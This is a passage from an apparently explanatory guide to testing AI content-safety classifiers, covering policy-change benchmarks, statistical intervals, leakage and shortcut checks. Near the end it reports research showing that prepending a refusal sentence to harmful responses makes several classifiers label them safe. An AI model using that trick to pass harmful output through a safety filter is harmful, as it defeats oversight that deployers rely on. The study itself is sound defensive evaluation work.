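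Some strong general models did worse than random guessing on pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a paired score of 18.8%, which suggests that it usually gave the same verdict for the same image. A model that Song and colleagues trained on matched pairs of this kind had the highest score, 72.1%. When they left out the part of the training that compares the two verdicts in a pair, average F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, so extra examples alone did not produce the gain.

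SafeEditBench is a smaller set of about 60 image pairs. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) started with unsafe images and edited each one to make a nearly identical safe version, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled all the images under five policies. The most permissive policy allows every image in the set, and the strictest forbids even a kiss.

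The researchers fine-tuned one model on the most permissive policy, which allowed every image. Its accuracy was 100% under that policy, but its F1 was 0 under the other four. It had learned to call everything safe because "safe" was the only label in its training data. A tester who had only the permissive policy would have seen a perfect score. Another model, fine-tuned on the strictest policy, had an F1 of 84.4% under that policy. Under the most permissive one, it wrongly flagged about 59% of the images, up from 53% before fine-tuning.

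These benchmarks use policies written for research. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) used the social network Bluesky's own policy and 4,000 Bluesky posts, which they labelled themselves. They tested Llama Guard 4, a Meta classifier that has fixed categories but can accept other instructions, first with its own categories and then with Bluesky's policy. On the randomly chosen posts, its F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.24. The posts from verified organisations were all harmless, and it flagged 15.3% of them with its own categories and 4.5% with Bluesky's policy. Changing the policy therefore changed its verdicts, mostly for the better.

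However, Llama 4 Scout, the general model that the researchers treat as its base, reached 0.44 with the same policy. Shieldstral, a classifier trained to work with different policies, also scored below its base model, with an F1 of 0.13 against 0.35. It flagged 34% of the random posts, while people had judged only 2.7% violating. These comparisons with base models, which are missing for the LPG probe, fit the idea that safety training can make a model worse at applying somebody else's rules. The F1 scores are rough, though, because fewer than 30 of the random posts were violating.

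Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of the policy they gave the general models. They supplied the names and short definitions of the labels, then added the reasons behind the policy, the detailed rules and exceptions, or both. The detailed rules raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts flagged. The models may not have applied those rules, however, because when so few posts violate the policy, almost anything that makes a model flag less will improve precision and probably F1. A stricter test would check whether the added rules cover the posts whose verdicts changed.

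### Adding exceptions and new terms

*SafePyramid*, by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed test of exceptions and new terms. It has 1,000 chatbot conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policy, L0, has 16 rules on average, which a reader can check one at a time. L1 adds exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can make one stricter, for a total of about 29. L2 has about 33 rules and uses a fictional framework with terms that the policy defines, so a model can't rely on prior knowledge.

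In this test, the model has to list the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven, instead of just labelling the conversation "safe" or "unsafe". The list counts as an exact match only if it has no omissions and no extras.

| Exact matches | L0: separate rules | L1: exceptions and conditions | L2: new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
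| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Some of the decline comes from the length of the policies. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's 54.0% at L0 would mean it judged each rule correctly about 96% of the time. At that accuracy, it would get exact matches on 33% of conversations at L1 and 28% at L2. Its actual 35.3% at L1 is therefore about what a longer list of rules would produce by itself, but its 12.9% at L2 is much lower. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the same calculation gives 18% at L1, and the actual figure was 2.0%. Real errors are not independent, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that exceptions and conditions are a much bigger problem for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b than for GPT-5.5.

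In the last row of the table, Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b one rule at a time, together with the parts of the policy that bear on it, and exact matches at L1 rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The classifier can often apply an exception when it appears next to the rule it modifies, so part of the problem seems to be connecting the two when they are apart. A deployer could organise a policy this way, but would have to run the classifier once for every rule.

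At L1, models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out. Test sets should therefore include cases where an exception nearly applies, like the one for wasps in the forum example. Models made a similar mistake with single rules. For example, they treated a claim the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it endorsed.

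Errors in the reference labels limit how high any exact-match score can go. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote among three of them decided which rules each conversation broke. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with these decisions more than 90% of the time, but a single wrong label makes a correct list of broken rules count as a failure.

### Two scores for the same classifier

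OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives two figures for the larger model that seem to conflict: 46.3% accuracy on an internal test and an F1 of 82.9% on the 2022 moderation set.

In the internal test, the model received several policies at once and gave a verdict under each. An item counted as correct only if every verdict matched the reference labels. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies per item, which can greatly affect the score. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right on 47% of items. The 46.3% is therefore compatible with fairly good performance on each individual policy. It can't be converted into an F1 score, which rises with every correct flag and doesn't count correctly permitted items.

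The 82.9% comes from different texts and a different task. OpenAI scored the 2022 set under its current internal policies and adapted one of them to account for later changes, but the reference labels date from 2022. Some apparent errors may reflect differences between the current and 2022 policies, and the adaptation may have removed others.

OpenAI made this classifier from gpt-oss-120b, which scored 32.5% on the internal test and 80.4% on the 2022 set. The extra training on applying policies added 13.8 points to the first score and 2.5 to the second. A general model can already do most of what the 2022 set requires, so a high F1 there mainly shows that a classifier recognises familiar kinds of harm. The internal test is closer to a test of policy-following, but it is not a paired test, because a text can break a rule on hate and comply with one on self-harm without the two policies conflicting.

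On ToxicChat, OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b a short prompt adapted from its internal policies and reported an F1 of 79.3%, while Suleymanov and colleagues first got 32%. Differences in the policy supplied and the unit of text judged probably explain much of this gap.

### When a policy-reading classifier is worth having

The argument for policy-reading classifiers is that platforms need different policies and keep changing them. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, point out that a policy-reading classifier needs only a new policy text after each change, while a conventional one needs new labelled data and retraining. Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, the company that released the CoPE model.

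Their training method resembles the policy-change tests. They wrote five versions of a policy for each of seven subjects, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five variants of each version, for example by removing one of the groups that a hate-speech policy protects. The same text then appeared in the training data with opposite labels under different policies, so the model could not succeed by learning which texts look bad.

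A policy-change test works only if the policies are clear. Under a rule such as "no offensive content about protected groups", a model can do well by guessing what most people find offensive. The researchers had a second model reword each policy, labelled the same texts under both wordings, and revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. A tester should do something similar before running the test. If people who know the rules can't agree whether an exception applies, the classifier's failure on that pair means little.

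On texts and policy variants held out from training, CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger general model. For uncivil language, the figures were 90% and 75%. Harassment was CoPE's weakest subject at 73%, and the researchers don't know whether the data or the subject caused the low score. All the tests were in English, and a single F1 for each subject doesn't show how often the model got the same text right under two conflicting policies. On Ethos, a public hate-speech set, CoPE scored 84%, while the fixed-category classifiers Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma scored 83% and 82%. Reading the policy seems to help little when the policy resembles what other classifiers learned in training.

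OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests considering such a classifier for more complex risks. To save computing power, its own system first uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to examine. A deployer with a settled policy and enough labels may therefore do better with a fixed-category classifier. That classifier will fail the removal and swap tests, but this matters only if the deployer expects to change the policy without retraining.

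## Working out what the sample size allows

Every test score is based on a limited number of items, and a different set from the same source would probably give a slightly different score. The invented classifier caught 285 of 300 violating items, but a classifier with a true recall (the share of such items it catches in the long run) of 93% or 96% could easily produce the same count. A confidence interval is a range of true values that fit the observed result reasonably well. If a tester drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value.

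### Intervals for recall and false alarms

The best-known formula is the Wald interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate, n is the number of items behind it, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For recall, n is the 300 violating items, not all 600 items in the corpus, and the interval runs from 92.5% to 97.5%. The formula is unreliable when p is close to 0% or 100%, as a good classifier's rates should be. If the classifier catches all 25 violating items in a category, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, even though 25 items are too few to establish that recall is perfect.

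The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For recall, the centre is 94.4% and the half-width is 2.5 points, so the interval is 91.9% to 96.9%. For the false alarm rate, the centre is 3.6% and the half-width is 2.0 points, so the interval is 1.6% to 5.6%. The actual false alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from about half the observed 3% to nearly double it. Each centre is closer to 50% than the observed rate because the formula in effect adds about four items to the sample, half of them successes and half failures.

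Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which the Wald interval relies on. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 test sets at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Wald intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with smaller sets. Wilson intervals came close to their target at every size, as did Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about the rate (here, that all values are equally likely) and update it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for a single score.

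*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports similar simulations for evalstats, a free software package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data. Seven of the twelve true rates were within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so these simulations are closer to a test of a good classifier than Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, which used evenly spread rates. Wald intervals contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. Wilson intervals contained it 94% to 96% of the time at every size from 15 to 100. The package uses Wilson intervals by default for a single yes-or-no measure such as recall.

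Both papers also warn against the ordinary bootstrap for small samples. This method redraws the test items thousands of times, with replacement, and uses the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the interval. If the original sample has no misses, none of the redrawn samples can have any, so the interval shrinks to a single value, as the Wald interval does.

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures and then applies the Wald formula, but considers the Wilson interval a reasonable alternative. Anglin also calculates how many items a given width requires. If the true recall is 95%, an Agresti–Coull interval of ±5 points requires 93 violating items, and one of ±2.5 points requires 314. Achieving ±5 points in each of the 12 invented categories would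 require 1,116 violating items, nearly four times as many as the corpus has. Even ±10 points requires 31 per category, and the corpus has only 25. If the classifier catches 24 of those 25, the Wilson interval for recall in that category is 80.5% to 99.3%.

### When a category has no misses

If the classifier makes no errors, there is a simpler calculation. Suppose its true miss rate is m and the items are independent. The chance that it catches all n items is then (1 − m)^n, which gets smaller as m rises. The upper bound is the value of m at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

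(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 25, the bound is 11.3%, so a category in which the classifier caught all 25 violating items could still have a miss rate of about one in nine. This bound is one-sided at 95%, meaning it allows a 5% risk of error, all on the high side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper bound to 13.7%.

A tester can also approximate the bound in their head as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small m, the natural logarithm of 1 − m is about −m. This gives 12% for 25 items and 1% for 300.

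The same formula gives the number of items a claim requires. Showing that recall is at least 99% takes 299 violating items without a miss, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 permitted items without a false alarm. The invented corpus has just enough violating items to have supported the recall claim if the classifier had caught them all, but it has only a tenth of the permitted items needed for the claim about false alarms.

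These numbers are minimums. A single miss raises the requirement for 99% recall from 299 items to 473. Even a classifier that meets the standard, with a true recall of 99.5%, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 items without a miss, so a tester who expects it to pass should collect many more.

With 12 categories, some will look good or bad by luck. If the true recall were 95% in every category, each 25-item category would have a 28% chance of a perfect score, and there would be an 80% chance that at least one category had three or more misses. A tester who singles out the worst category after seeing the results may only be describing bad luck. To be 95% confident that all 12 bounds hold, the tester can calculate each one at a confidence of 0.95^(1/12), or 99.57%. This is the Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for intervals on several comparisons. It raises the upper bound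 on the miss rate for a category with no misses from 11% to about 20%.

### How prevalence changes precision

If real traffic had one violating item per 1,000 and the classifier kept the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would fall from 96.9% to about 3%. The table uses the earlier formula, rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)), for 100,000 texts at several prevalences. Three of these prevalences come from data described in earlier sections.

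| Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (invented corpus) | 47,500 | 1,500 | 96.9% |
| 7.1% (toxic prompts in ToxicChat) | 6,745 | 2,787 | 70.8% |
| 2.7% (violating posts in the random Bluesky sample) | 2,565 | 2,919 | 46.8% |
| 0.1% (invented traffic) | 95 | 2,997 | 3.1% |
| 0.04% (self-harm in OpenAI's sampled prompts) | 38 | 2,999 | 1.3% |

As violating texts become rarer, the classifier makes fewer correct flags and slightly more false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a moderator reviewing its flags would see about 32 harmless texts for each violating one, and F1 would fall from 0.96 to 0.06.

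At this prevalence, the uncertainty about precision comes almost entirely from the false alarm rate. Precision falls from roughly 6% to 2% as the false alarm rate rises across its Wilson interval, from 1.6% to 5.6%, but stays at about 3% across the interval for recall. If the false alarm rate were 0.1%, nearly half of all flags would be correct, but the tester would need the 2,995 permitted items calculated above to show a rate that low.

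A tester might want to draw the test items from real traffic instead of using the artificial mix. If one item in 1,000 is violating, finding 300 of them by random sampling means reading about 300,000 texts. Reading only the texts that a classifier scores highly is much less work, but it biases the sample. If the tester collects violating items only from texts that the classifier under test has flagged, its recall on them will be 100% by construction. If another classifier selects the texts, the sample will lack the violating items that classifier misses, and the classifier under test may well miss the same ones.

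Reading a random sample of the unflagged texts as well removes the bias but may not give a useful answer. In the invented traffic, the classifier flags 3,092 of 100,000 texts. Suppose the tester reads all of these, finds the 95 violating ones, and then reads 3,000 of the 96,908 unflagged texts. Only five unflagged texts are violating, so there is an 85% chance that the sample contains none of them. If it does contain none, the zero-error bound for 3,000 texts is 0.1%, which allows up to about 97 violating texts among the unflagged texts. After reading more than 6,000 texts, the tester could show only that recall is at least about 50%, although it is actually 95%.

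### Comparing two classifiers on the same items

Suppose that a second invented classifier, B, catches 280 of the 300 violating items, five fewer than the original classifier, A. Because both judged the same items, the tester can sort the items by the two verdicts:

| Invented example | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 273 | 12 | 285 |
| A misses | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 280 | 20 | 300 |

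The 281 items on which A and B agree don't favour either. The comparison depends on the 19 discordant items, of which only A caught 12 and only B caught 7. If the classifiers were equally good, each discordant item would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7, in either direction, would then be 2 × 94,184 / 524,288, or about 0.36, which is the p-value of the exact McNemar test. A difference this large would be common between equally good classifiers, so the test gives little reason to prefer A.

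The total number of items each classifier caught is not enough to calculate the p-value. If A had caught everything B caught plus five more items, the totals would still be 285 and 280, but the discordant items would split 5 to 0 and the p-value would be 0.06. A deployer who has only the two published recall figures can't tell these cases apart, so testers should publish each classifier's verdict on every item.

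Arawjo recommends a version of the test called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. For the 12-to-7 split, it gives p = 0.26. The standard test is stricter than necessary, especially with few discordant items. In Arawjo's simulations with no real difference, the standard test reported a difference 1.0% of the time and mid-p 1.9%, both below the 5% that the significance level allows. When there was a real difference, mid-p detected it 33% of the time and the standard test 28%. With 19 discordant items, a split of 15 to 4 is needed to reach p < 0.05 on the standard test, but 14 to 5 is enough on mid-p.

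An interval for the difference is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large an advantage is consistent with the data. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each discordant count and two to the total before applying a Wald-type formula. Here it runs from 1.3 points in B's favour to 4.6 points in A's. A Wald interval that ignored the pairing would be wider, from 2.1 points in B's favour to 5.4 in A's.

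Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons instead. In Arawjo's tests, Bonett–Price had the better worst case, with 95% intervals that contained the true difference 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method. The Bayesian method detected real differences slightly more often, but Arawjo reports that it deteriorates beyond about 125 items, so Bonett–Price looks safer for the 300 violating items in the example.

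Published comparisons often include more than two classifiers. Five classifiers make ten pairs, and if the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level would be up to 40%. To correct the p-values, Arawjo usually recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for all the classifiers having judged the same items. The procedure becomes unreliable if any classifier has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome. A good classifier will usually have fewer than five misses in a category of 25, so comparisons within a category need Arawjo's recommended alternative, Shaffer's procedure.

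### An interval for F1

The Wilson formula needs a fixed number of items, each of which is either a success or a failure. F1 doesn't fit because it combines recall, calculated on the 300 violating items, with precision, calculated on the 294 flagged items, and the number flagged would be different in another sample. If TP is the number of violating items caught, FN the number of violating items missed and FP the number of false alarms, then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 570 / 594, or 0.960.

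Bowyer and colleagues derive an approximate standard error for F1, √(F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN)). In the example, this is 0.0082, so a Wald-type interval runs from 0.943 to 0.976. They include the formula mainly as a comparison, because the interval it gives has the same weakness near 1 as the Wald interval for recall.

They recommend a Bayesian method. The tester adds one to each of the four counts in the two-by-two table, then draws a few thousand plausible sets of true proportions from the corresponding Dirichlet distribution. The tester calculates F1 for each set and takes the middle 95% of those values as the interval. On the invented counts, this gives about 0.94 to 0.97. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true F1 about as often as they should, while bootstrap intervals contained it too rarely.

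Anglin similarly adjusts the bootstrap by adding one item to each of the four cells before resampling. In simulations with a prevalence of 10% and 30 to 100 texts, ordinary bootstrap intervals for F1 rarely reached 90% coverage, while the adjusted ones were almost always close to 95%. Either method would work for the invented corpus, but the result still wouldn't apply to another prevalence. The interval of 0.94 to 0.97 is therefore compatible with an F1 of 0.06 in traffic where one text in 1,000 is violating.

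### Paraphrases, translations and shared templates

All the calculations so far assume that items are independent. People who build corpora often break this assumption to save money, for example by paraphrasing one prompt several times, translating it, or putting different nouns into a template. If a classifier misses "How do I make a bomb at home?", it will probably also miss "What's the way to build a bomb in my house?", so the second question adds less information than an unrelated one would.

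How much clustering reduces the effective sample size depends on the number of items in each cluster, B, and on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters. It ranges from 0, when results within a cluster are no more alike than results from different clusters, to 1, when the classifier gets each cluster entirely right or entirely wrong. For clusters of equal size, the effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect, 1 + ρ(B − 1).

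Suppose the 300 violating items in the invented corpus consist of 60 original prompts and four paraphrases of each, and that ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the effective sample is 100 items. The Wilson interval for recall then widens from 91.9–96.9% to 88.8–97.8%. If ρ were 1, the effective sample would be 60, and even a perfect score on all 300 items would show only that the miss rate is below 4.9%, not below 1%.

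Responses to the same prompt also form clusters. Vidgen and colleagues tested classifiers on 608 unsafe chatbot responses, which came from at most 100 prompts, with an average of about six responses per prompt. At an assumed ρ of 0.3, the 608 responses would give about as much information as 240 independent ones.

Ignoring clusters can make an interval much too narrow. Anglin simulated 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a true rate of 90% and a ρ of about 0.11. Ordinary Agresti–Coull intervals contained the true rate only about 65% of the time.

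*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested language models playing games, and many of its trials shared a prompt. Resampling whole groups of related trials gave intervals for individual models that were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals. For the pooled result, the interval was 7.6 times as wide. Width grows with the square root of the design effect, so at a factor of 4.1, about 17 trials gave as much information as one independent trial. Repeated runs of one prompt are probably more alike than paraphrases, so a safety corpus containing paraphrases should lose less of its effective sample size.

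The sources disagree about the remedy. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate had correct coverage at every sample size they tested, and they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method suited to such data. Anglin later got close to 95% coverage by using the effective sample size in the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula and reducing it further when there were few clusters. The two simulations aren't directly comparable, because ρ was above 0.5 in most of Bowyer and colleagues' datasets and only about 0.1 in Anglin's. Closely matched paraphrases may have a high ρ, so the evidence for the Bayesian model is more relevant to them.

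A tester who is still building the corpus can narrow the interval by writing more original prompts and fewer variants of each. In Anglin's calculations for a rate of 90% and a ρ of 0.1, 400 texts in clusters of 10 give an interval of ±4.3 points, while 400 in clusters of 50 give ±9.3 points.

### What no interval covers

A confidence interval describes what would happen if the tester kept drawing items from the same source and labelling them in the same way. This description only partly fits a hand-written corpus, because nobody drew the items at random. The "source" is whatever else the same writers might have written with the same instructions. If they wrote only short, blunt questions, another 3,000 of their questions would narrow the interval without showing how the classifier handles long or indirect ones.

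Adding more items doesn't correct errors in the labels. When a language model supplied the labels, the evalstats package can adjust an average score such as accuracy using a random subset that people have also labelled. It estimates the model's average error on that subset, corrects the score, and widens the interval to reflect the uncertainty in the correction. It requires at least 15 human labels. Arawjo found that without such a correction, comparisons based on a model's yes-or-no labels could produce too many false findings, even when the model agreed well with people.

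The relevant figure can be far outside the interval. For example, the Wilson interval for the false alarm rate is 1.6% to 5.6%, but the rate under the betting company's policy was 10.2%.

A different mix of texts can have a similar effect on recall. If all 15 misses were in one category, recall for that category would be 40%. If that category also made up half of the violating texts in real traffic, recall in traffic would be about 70%, below the 91.9% lower bound of the interval calculated from the corpus.

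## Checking for leaked test items and shortcuts

A classifier can get a high score with a narrow interval for the wrong reason. Two such reasons are leakage and shortcuts, and the tester has to check for both directly. Leakage means that test items, or near copies of them, were in the classifier's training data, so it may have learned the answers to those particular items. A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the corpus but isn't what the policy is about. For example, if every violating item is a long role-play prompt and every permitted item is a short question, a classifier can score well by measuring length.

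### Matching test text against training text

The simplest check for leakage is to convert all texts to lower case, remove extra spaces, and search the training data for each test item. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) did this in *Baszta* for their Polish classifier, which has five categories of harm. They had considered testing it on PL-Guard, a benchmark of 900 hand-labelled texts, and found 899 of them in their training pool. The pool also contained 765 of the 900 texts in an adversarial version of the benchmark. The team had added both test sets as ordinary sources of training data and did not notice the overlap until this audit.

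Without the audit, they could have reported an F1 of 0.997 for separating unsafe texts from safe ones, a false alarm rate of 1.0%, and no loss of performance on the adversarial version. On the four public benchmarks they kept, Baszta's F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.67 and its false alarm rate from 10% to 86%. Those benchmarks define harm differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much memorisation raised the scores. Leakage also doesn't always produce a near-perfect score. On PL-Guard, F1 averaged over four separate categories was only 0.855.

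When only some test items match training items, the tester can drop them and score the rest. Górski and colleagues removed 149 of 1,000 items from a cyberbullying benchmark and 461 of 24,000 from a set of social media posts. But exact matching misses near copies, and they warn that some could remain in the cyberbullying benchmark because it comes from a larger corpus they also used for training.

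The previous section supposed that the invented corpus's 300 violating items were 60 original prompts with four paraphrases of each. If the 60 originals were in the training data, exact matching would remove them and leave all 240 paraphrases. If the classifier had caught all 60 originals, its recall would fall from 95% on the full set to 93.8% (225 of 240) on the paraphrases, and the tester might wrongly conclude that leakage had added only about one percentage point.

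Approximate matching catches some of these near copies. One common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. "How do I make a bomb at home?" and "How do I make a bomb at my home?" share 8 of 9 words, a similarity of 0.89. "What's the way to build a bomb in my house?" asks for the same thing but shares only 2 of 16 words with the first question, a similarity of 0.13. To find paraphrases like this, the tester can use a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Somebody then has to read the closest matches, because similar texts can have opposite labels, like the XSTest questions about killing a Python process and killing a person.

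These checks require the training data, which usually only the developer has. Górski and colleagues could not audit the other companies' classifiers they tested on the same benchmarks. When the training data is secret, outsiders often compare a classifier's scores on an old public corpus and on newer items, but leakage is only one of several possible causes of a difference.

### From a perfect score to zero

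In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) infer memorisation from a comparison of this kind. They work for Quickium, which has its own detector of attacks on language models, and they tested it against an existing detector, protectai-v2. They report that protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 items that overlap with public data and 0.000 on 200 later items from the JailbreakBench benchmark.

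The overlap is uncertain because the team doesn't report how many items match. Exact copies are unlikely, since a language model wrote the 50 texts for this purpose. However, the team acknowledges that the model may have reproduced attack patterns that were already public, which would be a looser kind of leakage.

Part of the collapse comes from the threshold. The detector flagged none of the violating items and 1% of the permitted ones. *GuardNet* presents 0.000 as the best F1 at any threshold, but this can't be right. Half of the JailbreakBench items are violating, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667. A better guide is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violating item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted one. It was 0.600, where 0.5 is chance. A lower threshold would have removed the zero, but no threshold would have made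 the detector good at this task. (Quickium's own detector reached 0.714, not far above the 0.667 for flagging everything, with a false alarm rate of 53%.)

The weak ranking may instead be because "attack" means different things in the two sets. Neves and colleagues define prompt injection as inserting malicious instructions to manipulate a model, and a jailbreak as an attack designed to get round its safety mechanisms. The violating JailbreakBench items are plain requests for help with harmful tasks, such as writing a phishing email. They don't try to override or disguise anything, so they are not attacks under either definition. If protectai-v2's policy covers only injections and jailbreaks, its verdicts were correct on 199 of the 200 items. To test for memorisation, the team would need new injections and jailbreaks, written after the detector's release and labelled under the detector's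 own definition.

Test items can also leak through the choice of threshold. The Quickium detector's F1 on the 50 items was 0.77 at the default threshold of 0.5. The published 0.92 is the best result from trying different thresholds on those same items, a practice the team warns makes scores too optimistic.

### Trying a rule that can't apply the policy

A classifier can learn a shortcut without seeing any test items, so text matching won't find it. A tester can check for shortcuts by measuring how well a trivial rule scores on the corpus. Górski and colleagues compared Baszta with another Polish classifier, Sójka, on a set of harmful prompts called Gadzi Język. Micro F1, which pools the counts from all categories, was 0.929 for Baszta and 0.903 for Sójka. A rule that labelled every prompt "crime" and nothing else scored 0.910, because 322 of the 333 test prompts had that label. Baszta's lead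 over Sójka was statistically significant, but neither classifier's micro F1 was much different from that of the rule, which ignores the text. Macro F1, the plain average of the five category scores, was more informative. The rule scored 0.197, Baszta 0.712 and Sójka 0.782.

The team also trained a simple statistical model on the frequency of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. On validation data from the same sources as the training data, its macro F1 was 0.868, compared with 0.911 for Baszta. On Gadzi Język, the simple model scored 0.462 and Baszta scored 0.496 at thresholds suited to ordinary use. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to get most of Baszta's score. Baszta may still do more than react to words, but these tests provide little evidence that it does.

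The way people collect a corpus can create unintended shortcuts. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited six benchmarks for models that judge images as well as text. In these benchmarks, a request can be safe in one scene and dangerous in another. For example, asking for the best camera settings to photograph a train is harmless from above a rail yard but dangerous from the track. One benchmark, MSSBench chat, has 1,200 cases, half of them unsafe. A rule that labels an image unsafe if its longest side is more than 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. Of the seven commercial models tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%.

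The rule works because the benchmark's makers took the safe images from an existing photo collection and found the unsafe ones on the web. Its accuracy does not come from fitting the cut-off to the same labels it was tested on. When Barrios and Barrios chose the cut-off on one half of the data and tested it on the other, they got 640 pixels in 197 of 200 random splits, and the accuracy was still 82.3%.

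Irrelevant features can reveal the labels in a text corpus, just as image size can in an image corpus. If the permitted items come from a forum and the violating ones from hired writers, then length, spelling or punctuation may reveal the source and therefore the label. To check for this, a tester can fit a rule to such features on half the corpus and score it on the other half. In the invented corpus, where half the items are violating, a rule with no useful information would be right about 50% of the time. If length alone gave 75%, the classifier's accuracy of 96% would be much less impressive.

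The tester can also run this check with part of the input hidden. On HoliSafe, another of the six benchmarks, one model separated safe from unsafe cases with an AUROC of 0.914 without the images. For an output guard, the tester could hide the response and measure how well the prompt alone predicts the label. If the prediction is almost perfect, the corpus barely tests whether the classifier uses the response.

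### Editing one thing at a time

If a trivial rule succeeds, the corpus contains a shortcut, but the classifier may not use it. To find out, the tester changes the feature the rule relies on without changing the meaning. The correct verdict stays the same, so the classifier's verdict should too. Barrios and Barrios put every MSSBench chat image on a same-sized canvas and retested four models. The AUROC of the two best fell by only 0.013 and 0.006, so those two were not relying on image size. The researchers also selected 88 pairs of images with matching sizes. The size rule scored 50% on these, while none of the seven commercial models scored more than about three points below its result on the full benchmark. Most of the models' performance therefore does not seem to depend on the size shortcut.

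*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined WildGuardMix, the training data for the WildGuard classifier. All 10,651 of its refusals in response to harmful prompts are labelled unharmful. In a second training set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. Refusals are usually harmless, so the labels may all be correct. But a classifier trained on them could learn the shortcut that any response containing a refusal is safe, even if harmful instructions follow.

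The researchers tested this by adding a refusal such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful responses. They tried three refusals on each response and counted a failure if at least one changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three other sentences, including one about Paris being the capital of France.

| Classifier | Recall before editing | Verdict changed by a refusal sentence | Verdict changed by a control sentence |
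|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all harmful responses, including those the classifier had already missed. WildGuard-7B originally caught 67.4%, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct flags. The effect grew as the refusal became more complete. Adding "I cannot" changed 4.6% of verdicts and adding "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.4%, but adding "fulfill your request" alone changed none.

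The first three classifiers were trained on the two audited datasets. The two Nemotron classifiers were trained on data that included 5,200 synthetic safe responses of many kinds, such as offers of other help. Refusal sentences affected these two hardly more than the controls did. This is consistent with the training data causing the shortcut, but the classifiers differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't train the same model on each kind of data separately.

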